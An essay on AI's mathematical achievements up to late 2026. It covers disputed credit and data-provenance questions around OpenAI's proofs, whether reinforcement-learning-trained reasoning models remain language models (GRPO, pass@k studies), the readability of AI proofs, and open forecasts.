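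In an example from *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026), a model that has seen three school problems may have to reason to solve a fourth, but after 10,000 it may solve the next one by something like muscle memory. This is a fair objection to treating a high score as proof of general intelligence, but it gives little reason to predict that a model will fail at the next olympiad, since human contestants also prepare by solving past problems.

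### Ten Erdős problems that were already solved

In October 2025, Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, claimed that GPT-5 had "found solutions" to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others. According to The Decoder, some of the company's researchers repeated the claim. Thomas Bloom, whose website had listed the problems as open, called it "a dramatic misinterpretation". On his site, "open" meant only that he didn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found papers he had missed.

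Weil deleted his post, and the researchers admitted the mistake. The claim that GPT-5 had solved unsolved problems was false when it was made. "Found solutions" would have been true if it had meant only that GPT-5 found existing papers containing the solutions.

The search was valuable because solutions can be hard to find when different fields use different terms for the same thing. Terence Tao considered this kind of tedious work the most immediate use for AI in mathematics. But finding existing solutions shouldn't count as fulfilling a forecast that AI would solve open problems.

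Lean can't detect when a known proof is mistaken for a new one, because it checks only whether the proof is correct. Establishing that a proof is new takes a thorough search or people who know the literature. The specialists who examined the unit-distance disproof of May 2026 treated it as new, although it reused known methods, so recall and retrieval don't explain that result.

Claude also had no accepted proof of the Riemann hypothesis to remember, though it could draw on decades of published number theory. Even when a model remembers every result and technique that a new proof needs, the model or its user still has to work out which ones to combine.

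### Whether OpenAI's model learned from private drafts

Unpublished work is harder to rule out as a source than a published paper. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had been using several language models, including OpenAI's Codex, in their work on fluid equations. In a statement quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*, Buckmaster says they had put all their drafts into Codex. He asked OpenAI whether its model had trained on those sessions or had access to them, and was told that it did not look up user data. He says he asked again about training and got no answer.

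Buckmaster wrote at the time that he didn't know whether OpenAI had used the pair's data. Two weeks later, in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), he said there was "so much circumstantial evidence" that "they" knew more about the pair's work than they admitted, adding that "they" could mean the AI agents.

OpenAI says none of its researchers or agents saw any of the pair's work before publication, and that nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It acknowledges that rumours about the two mathematicians prompted its effort. It also says it "cannot rule out" that de-identified data from their use of its products helped improve its models, though it considers this unlikely.

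These statements don't contradict each other, because an agent may lack access to a user's files even if the model behind it was trained on text derived from them. OpenAI began training the model on 28 August, while the pair's project was under way, so the timing doesn't rule this out. Searching the training data for distinctive passages from the drafts would give much better evidence than either side's account.

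OpenAI's main argument for independence is that the proofs differ significantly. For the Euler equations, even the results differ, because the pair's fluid blows up under an outside force and OpenAI's blows up without one. These differences make copying less likely, but a model could still have picked up a general strategy from the drafts, or from the published work of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, who, Scientific American reports, originally developed the approach.

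A separate dispute concerns credit. Buckmaster says OpenAI offered to put him on its paper if he dropped Alpöge, who works for a competitor. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI denies trying to deprive Alpöge of credit for his own work, but has apologised for one remark, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*.

Even if the model learned from the drafts, recall would not explain the Navier–Stokes proof, because there is no sign that the pair had a complete proof for it to copy. OpenAI says that when it contacted them, it learned they had solved the forced Euler problem. The drafts could still have helped greatly by supplying a method and showing that it was promising. In that case, a forecast that AI would solve the Navier–Stokes problem would still have come true, but the proof would be weaker evidence that the agents found the approach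 themselves.

### The demand for replication

Andrew Sutherland, who later checked the Riemann proof, raised a similar concern about the results OpenAI released in October 2026. The company said one agent had produced nearly all of them from a single prompt. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* quotes Sutherland as saying that people should treat such claims "as unverified" until OpenAI releases the model and others can replicate the results.

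OpenAI published the model's reasoning but withheld the exact prompts and the computing time for each problem, although its advisory group had recommended publishing prompts and computing costs. A prompt can contain a hint, so nobody outside the company can tell how much help the model had.

Sutherland questions how the model got its results, not whether the proofs are correct, so the objection matters mainly for forecasts about AI working alone. The October results should count only provisionally when judging those forecasts.

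Replication will also become harder to interpret because the solutions are now public. A later model might reproduce them from memory, and the same model might find them if it can search the web. A better test would be for mathematicians outside OpenAI to choose new open problems, write the prompts and count every failure.

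## Whether models trained by reinforcement learning are still language predictors

Nearly every result since late 2024 that overturned a prediction about language models came from a reasoning model, which had learned from its own attempts at problems as well as from existing text. Many critics had made their predictions about a narrower class of model. Bender and Koller wrote about "any pure LM", and LeCun about "Auto-Regressive LLMs". If reasoning models are a different kind of system, a critic can accept their olympiad medals and still say that the prediction did not apply to them.

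### One training step on one problem

Researchers call the usual method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, because it uses problems whose answers a program can verify. Take the MATH problem about Tom's marbles (one red, one green, one blue and three identical yellow ones), from which he can choose 7 different pairs. One training step on it goes like this:

1. The model writes several solutions, often eight. They differ because a program picks each token partly at random. Suppose that two solutions end in 7, four end in 15 because they treat the yellow marbles as different from each other, and two end in 6 because they forget the pair of yellows.
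2. A program compares each final answer with the answer key. It gives the two right solutions a reward of 1 and the other six a reward of 0, whatever the working looks like.
3. GRPO, a common version of the method, compares each reward with the group's average, which is 0.25 here. The right solutions are 0.75 above the average and the wrong ones 0.25 below it.
4. The training procedure adjusts the parameters so that the tokens in the right solutions become a little more likely and those in the wrong ones a little less likely. A bigger difference from the average means a bigger adjustment.

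If the model tended to note early in its correct solutions that the yellow marbles are identical, it will do so more often in future. Over thousands of problems, these changes can add up to general habits, such as checking a result or starting again after a dead end.

Pretraining makes the tokens that appear in existing text more likely and others less likely, treating every token in that text as right. After reinforcement learning, the network still returns a probability for each possible next token, but that probability no longer estimates how existing text would continue, because it now depends on what tended to earn a reward. A reasoning model is therefore still a language model if the term describes how a system writes, but arguably not if it describes what the system learned to do.

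### The case that they are a different kind of system

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles to test how well AI handles unfamiliar tasks, had long argued that language models would not scale to general intelligence. When OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 in December 2024, he wrote, in a passage Willison quotes, that it "represents a form of deep learning-guided program search". By Chollet's account, o3 searches through possible chains of thought, and the underlying language model only guides the search. Willison also doubted that o1 and o3 still counted as language models, since they clearly did more than predict the next token.

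*Francois Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI*, a forum discussion, includes his argument that a system can handle a new task only if it has a stock of reusable functions and can recombine them into a new program. In his view, language models had plenty of these functions but had long lacked the ability to recombine them, and "The o series of models fixes that."

Chollet admitted that he could only speculate about how o3 worked, and his case depends on what kind of search it did. If a separate program steered o3 through many candidate chains of thought, then o3 was a larger system with a language model inside it, like AlphaProof. But a model can also search within a single text by trying an idea, giving it up and trying another. DeepSeek R1, whose developers published their method, works this way. This also fits OpenAI's statement about o1, reported in *OpenAI's o1 “Strawberry”*, that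 reinforcement learning "teaches the model how to think productively using its chain of thought". However, Chollet says that o3 could use tens of millions of tokens on one puzzle, which suggests many attempts and some way of choosing among them.

The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati and his colleagues make a more limited claim in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025). They say reasoning models add two things to earlier models "pre-trained solely on our digital footprints": extra work when answering, beyond guessing the likeliest answer, and further training on the model's own attempts that ended in verified solutions. On this account, whatever verified the solutions deserves some of the credit, but no new kind of network is required. They also doubt that the text a model produces before its answer is reasoning, because studies have often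 found that it doesn't lead logically to the solution.

Gary Marcus reaches a conclusion like Chollet's for a different reason. He considers a model partly symbolic if it searches through several solutions and combines the results.

### The case that they are the same kind

A reasoning model writes the same way as any other chatbot. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) describes each reasoning token as "autoregressively generated" from the prompt and the tokens before it. *State over Tokens* (2025) notes that models produce the reasoning and the final answer by the same process. LeCun's word "autoregressive" describes how a model writes, regardless of how it was trained, so it covers reasoning models.

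OpenAI presented its 2025 olympiad system as a language model too. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025), researcher Jerry Tworek said it came from continued training of general-purpose base models, with "very little IMO-specific work". Alex Wei credited advances in "general-purpose reinforcement learning" and in using more computation when answering. His team's technique for tasks that are hard to mark went beyond the simple check in the marble example. Google's Gemini Deep Think reportedly also combined reinforcement learning with extra thinking time.

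These descriptions don't settle the matter, because a critic can agree that a language model was the starting point and still attribute the success to the later training. But if training defines a language model, some models that write long reasoning as R1 does still qualify. DeepSeek trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model with 7 billion parameters, to predict solutions that R1 had written, a process known as distillation. The smaller model received no rewards and learned only to predict text, so it meets Bender and Koller's definition of a language model. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the distilled model solved clearly more problems than its base model, however many attempts both had.

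The reasoning came from R1, which had learned it through reinforcement learning, and a critic could raise this as an objection. But a critic who does so concedes that a system can learn to reason by predicting text if the text contains enough reasoning.

### What reinforcement learning adds

Yue and colleagues set out to discover whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes it use old ones more reliably. They relied on a measure called pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts gets the right answer. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then:

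pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Two of the eight solutions were right, so a reasonable estimate of p for the marble problem is 1/4. That gives a pass@1 of 25%, a pass@2 of 44% and a pass@8 of 90%.

Training can raise a model's pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, when k is small but lower it when k is large. Suppose a base model has a 2% chance per attempt of solving each of two problems, and training raises that chance to 60% on the first problem but lowers it to zero on the second. The average pass@1 rises from 2% to 30%, while the average pass@256 falls from 99% to 50%.

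Yue and colleagues found this pattern in models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained models did better on the first attempt, but the base models overtook them on every mathematics test set when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one of these sets, Minerva, the largest base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, the base models could also solve nearly all the problems that their trained versions could.

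Lucky guesses could inflate such results. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. The researchers therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems that the models had answered correctly. On AIME 2024, they found at least one sound solution for five of six problems from the base model and for four of six from the trained model.

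"Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?" (2025) concluded that a trained model's reasoning ability is "bounded by the base model", at least with current methods. The finding makes reinforcement learning look less impressive, but it doesn't help critics who said that pure language models can't do mathematics, because if the ability was already in the base model, it came from predicting text.

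Yue and colleagues won a runner-up award for best paper at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and their conclusion has drawn several replies. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) argues that a falling pass@256 doesn't show that a model has learned nothing new. Training typically uses eight attempts per problem. If one succeeds, the estimated chance that an attempt succeeds is 1/8, which gives a pass@256 of 1 − (7/8)²⁵⁶, or practically 100%. More training on that problem can't improve this figure. It only makes the model favour the solutions it already writes most often, and may worsen its performance on other problems.

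In Chen and colleagues' experiment, training from the fifth to the twentieth pass through the problems raised pass@1 on two hard test sets from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The trained model solved some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it failed a larger number that the base model had solved. When the researchers trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests.

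A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a problem when all eight of its attempts fail, because every reward equals the average. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) identifies this as the reason standard training stays within the base model's limits, since the hardest problems yield no successful solution to reinforce. If each wrong attempt instead carries a fixed penalty, training can still make the failed approaches less likely, and other approaches more likely as a result.

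Failing 256 times doesn't prove that a model lacks an ability, though. If its chance of success is one in a thousand, it will fail all 256 attempts 77% of the time. Some of the abilities that seemed new may therefore have already been there and just become more likely to show.

For long problems, the difference between the two is small in practice. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) starts from the same exponential decline as LeCun's formula and argues that a model can therefore reach previously unreachable solutions by getting better at skills it already has. Suppose a proof takes 100 steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time. It will complete the proof about once in 38,000 attempts, so even 256 attempts give it less than a 1% chance. If training raises its accuracy per step to 99%, without teaching it any new kind of step, it will succeed 37% of the time.

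The same point weakens another argument for the view that reinforcement learning adds nothing new. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes research in which the training significantly affected fewer than 3% of token positions, and always favoured a token that was already among the base model's top five choices. But with five choices at each of 100 positions, there are about 10⁷⁰ possible texts. A model can choose one of the base model's top five tokens at every position and still write a text that the base model would practically never produce.

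Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, measured how much those few choices matter. They compared a 4-billion-parameter base model with its trained version on 120 AIME problems. Training had raised pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then let the base model write the solutions, but substituted the trained model's token wherever the two models' top choices differed. These substitutions, at about 4% of positions, raised the base model's score to 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain from training. The solutions also became almost twice as long, because each substituted token changed what the base model wrote next.

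Forcing the base model to begin with the word "Alright", as the trained model always did, raised its score to 13.2%, so the base model evidently had some ability that its usual openings didn't bring out. But the later tokens borrowed from the trained model added another 5.2 points, and using the base model's own top choices at the same positions gave only a small part of that gain.

The researchers also tried to get the same improvement without using a model trained by reinforcement learning, by making the base model's most likely texts more likely. This raised its score on 500 problems from MATH from 71.1% to 73.5%, compared with 84.4% for the trained model, and brought no consistent gain on the AIME. The technique often failed on long solutions, leaving 22.4% of AIME responses without a final answer, so a better version might raise scores more. But the result is evidence against the idea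 that reinforcement learning only makes a model more confident in what it already prefers.

Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, examined a one-billion-parameter model at 13 points during its training. Its pass@1 on GSM8K rose from 58.0% to 61.3%. They planted arithmetic mistakes in its working and trained simple classifiers to detect them from the network's internal state. The classifiers did about equally well throughout, so the training doesn't seem to have given the model a clearer internal signal of errors. Contrary to the pattern Yue and colleagues found, pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9%, but that is a difference of only three problems out of 128. The first measurement came after 200 training steps, so the study can't show what changed before then.

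All these experiments used fairly small models. Nobody outside OpenAI and Google can repeat them on the 2025 olympiad systems, because neither company has released the base models. It is therefore unknown whether either base model could have written a valid olympiad proof in, say, 10,000 attempts.

### Four predictions under two readings

The table shows how four predictions score if reasoning models count as language models, and if only models trained to predict text do.

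| Prediction | Its target | Reasoning models count | Only text prediction counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bender and Koller: arithmetic is out of reach | "any pure LM" | Failed | Failed |
| Petrov and colleagues: severe limits on olympiad proofs | "current LLMs" | True when made, later overtaken | Not a possible reading |
| Chollet: no adapting to novelty | "LLMs", with an exception | Failed | Undecided |
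| LeCun: long answers are doomed | "Auto-Regressive LLMs" | Failed | Undecided |

Bender and Koller's prediction fails whether or not models trained by reinforcement learning count as language predictors, because GPT-3, which learned only to predict text, could already add in 2020. Petrov and colleagues' term included reasoning models, since all six models in their original test were of that kind.

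Chollet's claim applies to new tasks in general, including those in mathematics. *Francois Chollet on the limitations of LLMs in reasoning* quotes him as saying that language models can't adapt to novelty, at least until people start "using them in a search loop, etc." Willison also quotes his later statement that passing the first ARC-AGI test shows "non-zero fluid intelligence". His claim failed if o3 was a language model working without an outside loop, but if o3 was a search system, it falls under his exception. The "etc." could extend that exception to almost any later improvement, which would make the claim hard to test.

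Whether LeCun's prediction failed depends on which reading is used, but his own words favour the broad one. His argument about long answers applies to any autoregressive model, so the prediction failed. *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun* records that in the 2024 interview he referred to "the type of LLMs that we are working with today", which could limit a claim to the models of that year, but he was talking about understanding the physical world.

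Someone who prefers the narrow reading can still defend the prediction, because no model trained only to predict text is publicly known to have written a gold-medal set of olympiad proofs. The prediction would fail under the narrow reading too if a distilled model, trained only to predict the text of stronger models, solved five problems at a new olympiad.

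## The claim that models prove theorems without explaining them or building theory

After the results of autumn 2026, many mathematicians accepted that AI could prove famous theorems but objected that its proofs explained very little. They thought mathematics exists to help people understand why things are true, and that a proof nobody can follow doesn't do this.

James Maynard, a Fields medallist at Oxford, told NPR that it had been very difficult to get any human understanding out of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University who uses AI in his own research, thought the proof could help the field after serious rewriting. He complained that the paper doesn't show which parts are important, which are routine, or how an idea in one place is used in another. On 11 September, three days after OpenAI's announcement, Maynard and 24 other Fields medallists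 published a statement criticising "misaligned goals" between AI companies and mathematicians. OpenAI then set up its mathematics advisory group, but said the group would not advise it on how fast to pursue new results.

The Algorithmic Bridge collects similar criticism of the Riemann proof. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said that mathematics is about the question "why?" and that the proof "doesn't answer it at all". Andrew Granville of the Université de Montréal and Brian Conrad of Stanford instead criticised Alpöge's decision to publish when he did. Granville called what Alpöge released "garbled" and thought he should have written an intelligible account first. Conrad found it outrageous that Alpöge had released a proof he did not fully understand.

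Terence Tao said that "we've learned almost nothing mathematically" from the Riemann proof and compared the method to strip-mining, according to The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*. He calls the knowledge that surrounds a proof the "penumbra". Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann* explains that someone who works on a theorem for months tries many ideas that fail and learns why. That person then knows which steps matter and can write for readers who need to know that too.

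### Whether mathematicians said this before AI succeeded

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) complains in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* of a "neverending shell game". People deny that AI will do something, claim after it happens that nobody ever denied it, and then name the next thing that would really impress them. The complaint would apply to mathematicians if they began to care about understanding only after AI had solved a Millennium problem.

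But the idea is much older. In his 1994 essay "On proof and progress in mathematics", the Fields medallist William Thurston wrote that mathematicians are not trying to meet "some abstract production quota of definitions, theorems and proofs". He measured their success by whether their work helps people understand mathematics and think about it more clearly.

Interviewers had also asked a number of mathematicians about almost exactly this case: how they would feel if AI produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Lean accepted and no human could understand. The interviews took place over about a year and a half, all before Alpöge's announcement, according to HeadTopics' *AIによるリーマン予想証明の可能性と人間的理解のジレンマ*. Jordan Ellenberg of the University of Wisconsin said that he would not regard 20 billion tokens of unreadable Lean as a proof for himself. Kevin Buzzard imagined a billion lines defining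 one function after another without explanation, and found the idea absurd. But Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, thought such a proof would be a major achievement if several checkers accepted it, even if nobody understood it at first, because researchers could then study it piece by piece.

The problem had come up in computer science too. In *ProofOptimizer*, Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues (2026) trained language models to simplify Lean proofs because the long proofs AI produced were hard to learn from.

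People were raising this objection before September, so they did not invent it then as an excuse. It is also mostly a judgement about what proofs are worth, and someone can hold it without having predicted that AI would fail. Tao made both a forecast and a judgement of this kind. His guess that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050 was far too late. But he had already said in the interviews that solving a problem does not always produce a clear explanation, so his disappointment with the proof was consistent with that view.

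Aaronson's complaint is fairer when applied to people who said that AI could never prove such theorems and now say that proving them was never the point.

### Whether people can make the proofs readable

Daniel Litt pointed out in the same interviews that a proof can be hard to understand because it is badly explained or because it is so complicated that nobody could read it in a lifetime. If it is only badly explained, mathematicians can work on it, with help from AI, until they understand it.

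On the day Alpöge announced his proof, Quanta Magazine reported that he expected it to be "massively simplified, likely immediately". He was right in one sense, because within five days his colleagues and Claude cut the Lean code by 99.6%. But much of the original code was unnecessary, and Techno-Science's *Hypothèse de Riemann : une blague ?* (2026) cautions that even the shorter code is not an argument written for mathematicians to study.

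A better example is the proof of the weaker quasi-Riemann hypothesis that OpenAI's model produced in October. OpenAI's paper was 49 pages long, but a few weeks later Radziwiłł said he had reduced the argument to half a page. Evidently, at least some unreadable AI proofs contain a short idea.

On 2 December, Olga Holtz, a mathematician at Berkeley, published a six-page note on the Riemann proof, "The Riemann Hypothesis for humans". MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) describes its main result, the fourth-power criterion:

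1. Define a certain weighted sum over prime numbers, which measures how evenly they are distributed.
2. Look at it only at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81, 256 and so on. Multiply the value at j⁴ by 4j³, which is roughly the distance to the next fourth power, so that each value stands for the numbers up to the next one.
3. Add up the results. If the total never grows faster than a certain rate, the Riemann hypothesis is true.

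The reason is that a zero in the wrong place would make the total swing upward past the limit. Holtz proves this in a few pages, but she relies on the Lean proof for the hardest part, which is showing that the total stays within the limit. She therefore explains why this inequality would be enough, but not why it is true. She wrote her note with help from ChatGPT, so a language model contributed to the explanation as well as to the proof.

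History gives some reason to expect simpler proofs to follow. In 1905, Emanuel Lasker published a 97-page proof of a theorem in algebra. Sixteen years later, Emmy Noether proved a more powerful theorem in 43 pages, and modern proofs of Lasker's theorem take less than a page, as *the specter of simpler proofs* (2018) notes. Lasker worked by hand, though, and the best-known computer-assisted proof is a less encouraging precedent. It shows that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match, and it relies on a computer to check a huge number of cases. Tao said in the interviews that nobody has yet found a conceptually clear proof.

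People can also learn from an AI result without following the original proof closely. In August 2026, Claude failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but found an argument that more than 67.25% of the zeros it concerns lie where Riemann said they do, according to *How Far Apart Are Two Proofs?* (2026). Youness Lamzouri, a mathematician at the University of Lorraine, then confirmed Claude's progress by a more intuitive method and went further. In Live Science's *AI's failed attempt to crack the Riemann hypothesis*, he compares Claude to big machines digging up treasure at an archaeological site, where people would dig carefully to learn how it got there. The unit-distance disproof was even more useful, since other mathematicians adapted its method within a week.

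The objection accurately described the largest proofs when they came out. Neither the Navier–Stokes paper nor the Riemann code gave experts an explanation of its proof. The broader claim that models can never explain their proofs is undecided. Adam Brown, a researcher at Google DeepMind, said in the interviews that he hopes AI will become better than people at explaining mathematics too.

The shortest explanations so far came from Radziwiłł and Holtz, who had to decide what mattered. A fair test would be to give a model a new proof, ask it to explain the main idea, and see whether specialists could reconstruct the argument from that explanation.

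### Whether models build theory

The objection about theory is separate, because a clear proof might still contain no new theory. In March 2026, Tao still expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis to need new mathematics or a new connection between fields. Maynard had said much the same after his work with Larry Guth on a related problem in 2024. Maynard thought that their techniques were not the right ones and that the hypothesis would need "some big idea from somewhere else" (quoted by kwnorton in *The Absurd Mathematician*).

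Maynard's description may fit the proof well. The proof adapts ideas that mathematicians developed for the Weil conjectures, which include an analogue of the Riemann hypothesis. Combining known ideas in a way nobody had managed before is a considerable achievement, but it is not the same as founding a new field.

Maynard was also cautious about Claude's August result. He told Scientific American that there was "no pathway" from such approaches to the Riemann hypothesis. Even a proof that 100% of the zeros are in the right place would not have been enough to prove the hypothesis, because infinitely many exceptions can make up 0% of the total, as square numbers do among all whole numbers. According to Holtz, the November proof works through an inequality about primes instead, so it does not contradict Maynard.

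In August, Alberto of The Algorithmic Bridge anticipated a proof by writing that solving the Riemann hypothesis "doesn't make one Riemann", because Riemann had to think of it first. He argues that great problems are harder for people to solve than to invent, and that the reverse seems true for machines. One hypothesis is weak evidence for a general rule, but his claim fits Noam Brown's remark that month that Astra was not posing interesting conjectures.

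### The race for elliptic curves of high rank

A contest over elliptic curves shows how far a model can get without answering the larger question. An elliptic curve is given by an equation such as y² = x³ − 2, and mathematicians look for solutions in which x and y are whole numbers or fractions. One is x = 3, y = 5, since 25 = 27 − 2. The tangent to the curve at that point meets the curve again at another solution, x = 129/100, y = 383/1000. Drawing more lines and reflecting the points where they meet the curve gives every such solution from the first, so this curve has rank 1. A curve of rank 2 needs two independent starting points, a curve of rank 3 needs three, and so on.

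Elliptic curves of high rank are very hard to find. Mathematicians took 18 years to get from rank 28 to rank 29, which Noam Elkies and Zev Klagsbrun reached in 2024. Epoch AI's *Elliptic Curves over Q of Large Rank* then challenged AI to find a curve of rank at least 30. In August 2026, Claude, working with Alpöge and the cryptographer Ava Howell, found one. They then found a curve of rank at least 31. According to Spektrum's *Zahlentheorie*, the prompt was fairly simple. It defined rank, asked for a curve with 30 independent points and specified the format of the answer.

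The Elliptic Curve Rank Leaderboard's *curve #302* gives the second curve's equation, which includes one coefficient with 67 digits and another with 99. It also lists the 31 points, so anyone can check with a computer that they lie on the curve and are independent.

Even so, in the headline of its November report, Quanta Magazine said the race showed "AI's current limits". One clear limit is that these curves don't settle whether ranks can be arbitrarily high, which is what number theorists want to know. The new record only rules out a maximum below 31. Epoch AI had hoped that any AI solution to its problem would come from a useful new idea, but the equation and the list of points don't show whether Claude had one.

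### Predictions still running

Several forecasts about AI and mathematics were still open in early December 2026. Some have deadlines, while others can't be settled without a test that the forecasters did not specify.

| Forecaster | Prediction | Date or possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Tom Brown, Anthropic | Models "could be once-in-a-generation scientists" in key fields | Early September 2027 |
| Miles Brundage | AI will do eight of ten tasks, one of which is translating 20 papers into formal proofs | End of 2027 |
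| Gary Marcus | AI will not be able to translate arbitrary proofs into formal ones | 2029 |
| Tamay Besiroglu | AI will write papers good enough for the *Annals of Mathematics* | March 2030 |
| Abhishek Saha | Mathematicians can cut the Riemann proof to under 10,000 readable pages, perhaps under 1,000 | A complete version that people have checked |
| Scott Aaronson | He will never again prove a theorem because anyone needs him to | His lifetime |
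| Edward Witten | A proof of the Yang–Mills mass gap is "pretty far off" | No date given |

Brown's forecast, quoted in Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026), has a deadline but will be hard to score. He said only that models "could" reach the level of a once-in-a-generation scientist, and people disagree about who qualifies.

Saha, a mathematician at Queen Mary University of London, gave his page counts to WIRED. The two long written versions of the proof already fell between his two figures, but nobody had fully reviewed either. If one of them passes review, the first part of his prediction will have come true, though the lower figure would still be open.

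The Clay Institute's prize decision, which can't come before late 2028, will be another test of whether mathematicians accept the proof.

Witten offered his guess to Mint "at the risk of possibly sounding foolish". A proof in 2027 would clearly refute it and one in 2050 would not, but people could argue about most dates in between. His guess is the most useful forecast in the table for judging whether models can build theory, because he thinks the mass gap has no groundwork like Balaban's. A model that proved the mass gap without expert guidance would probably have had to develop much of the theory itself.
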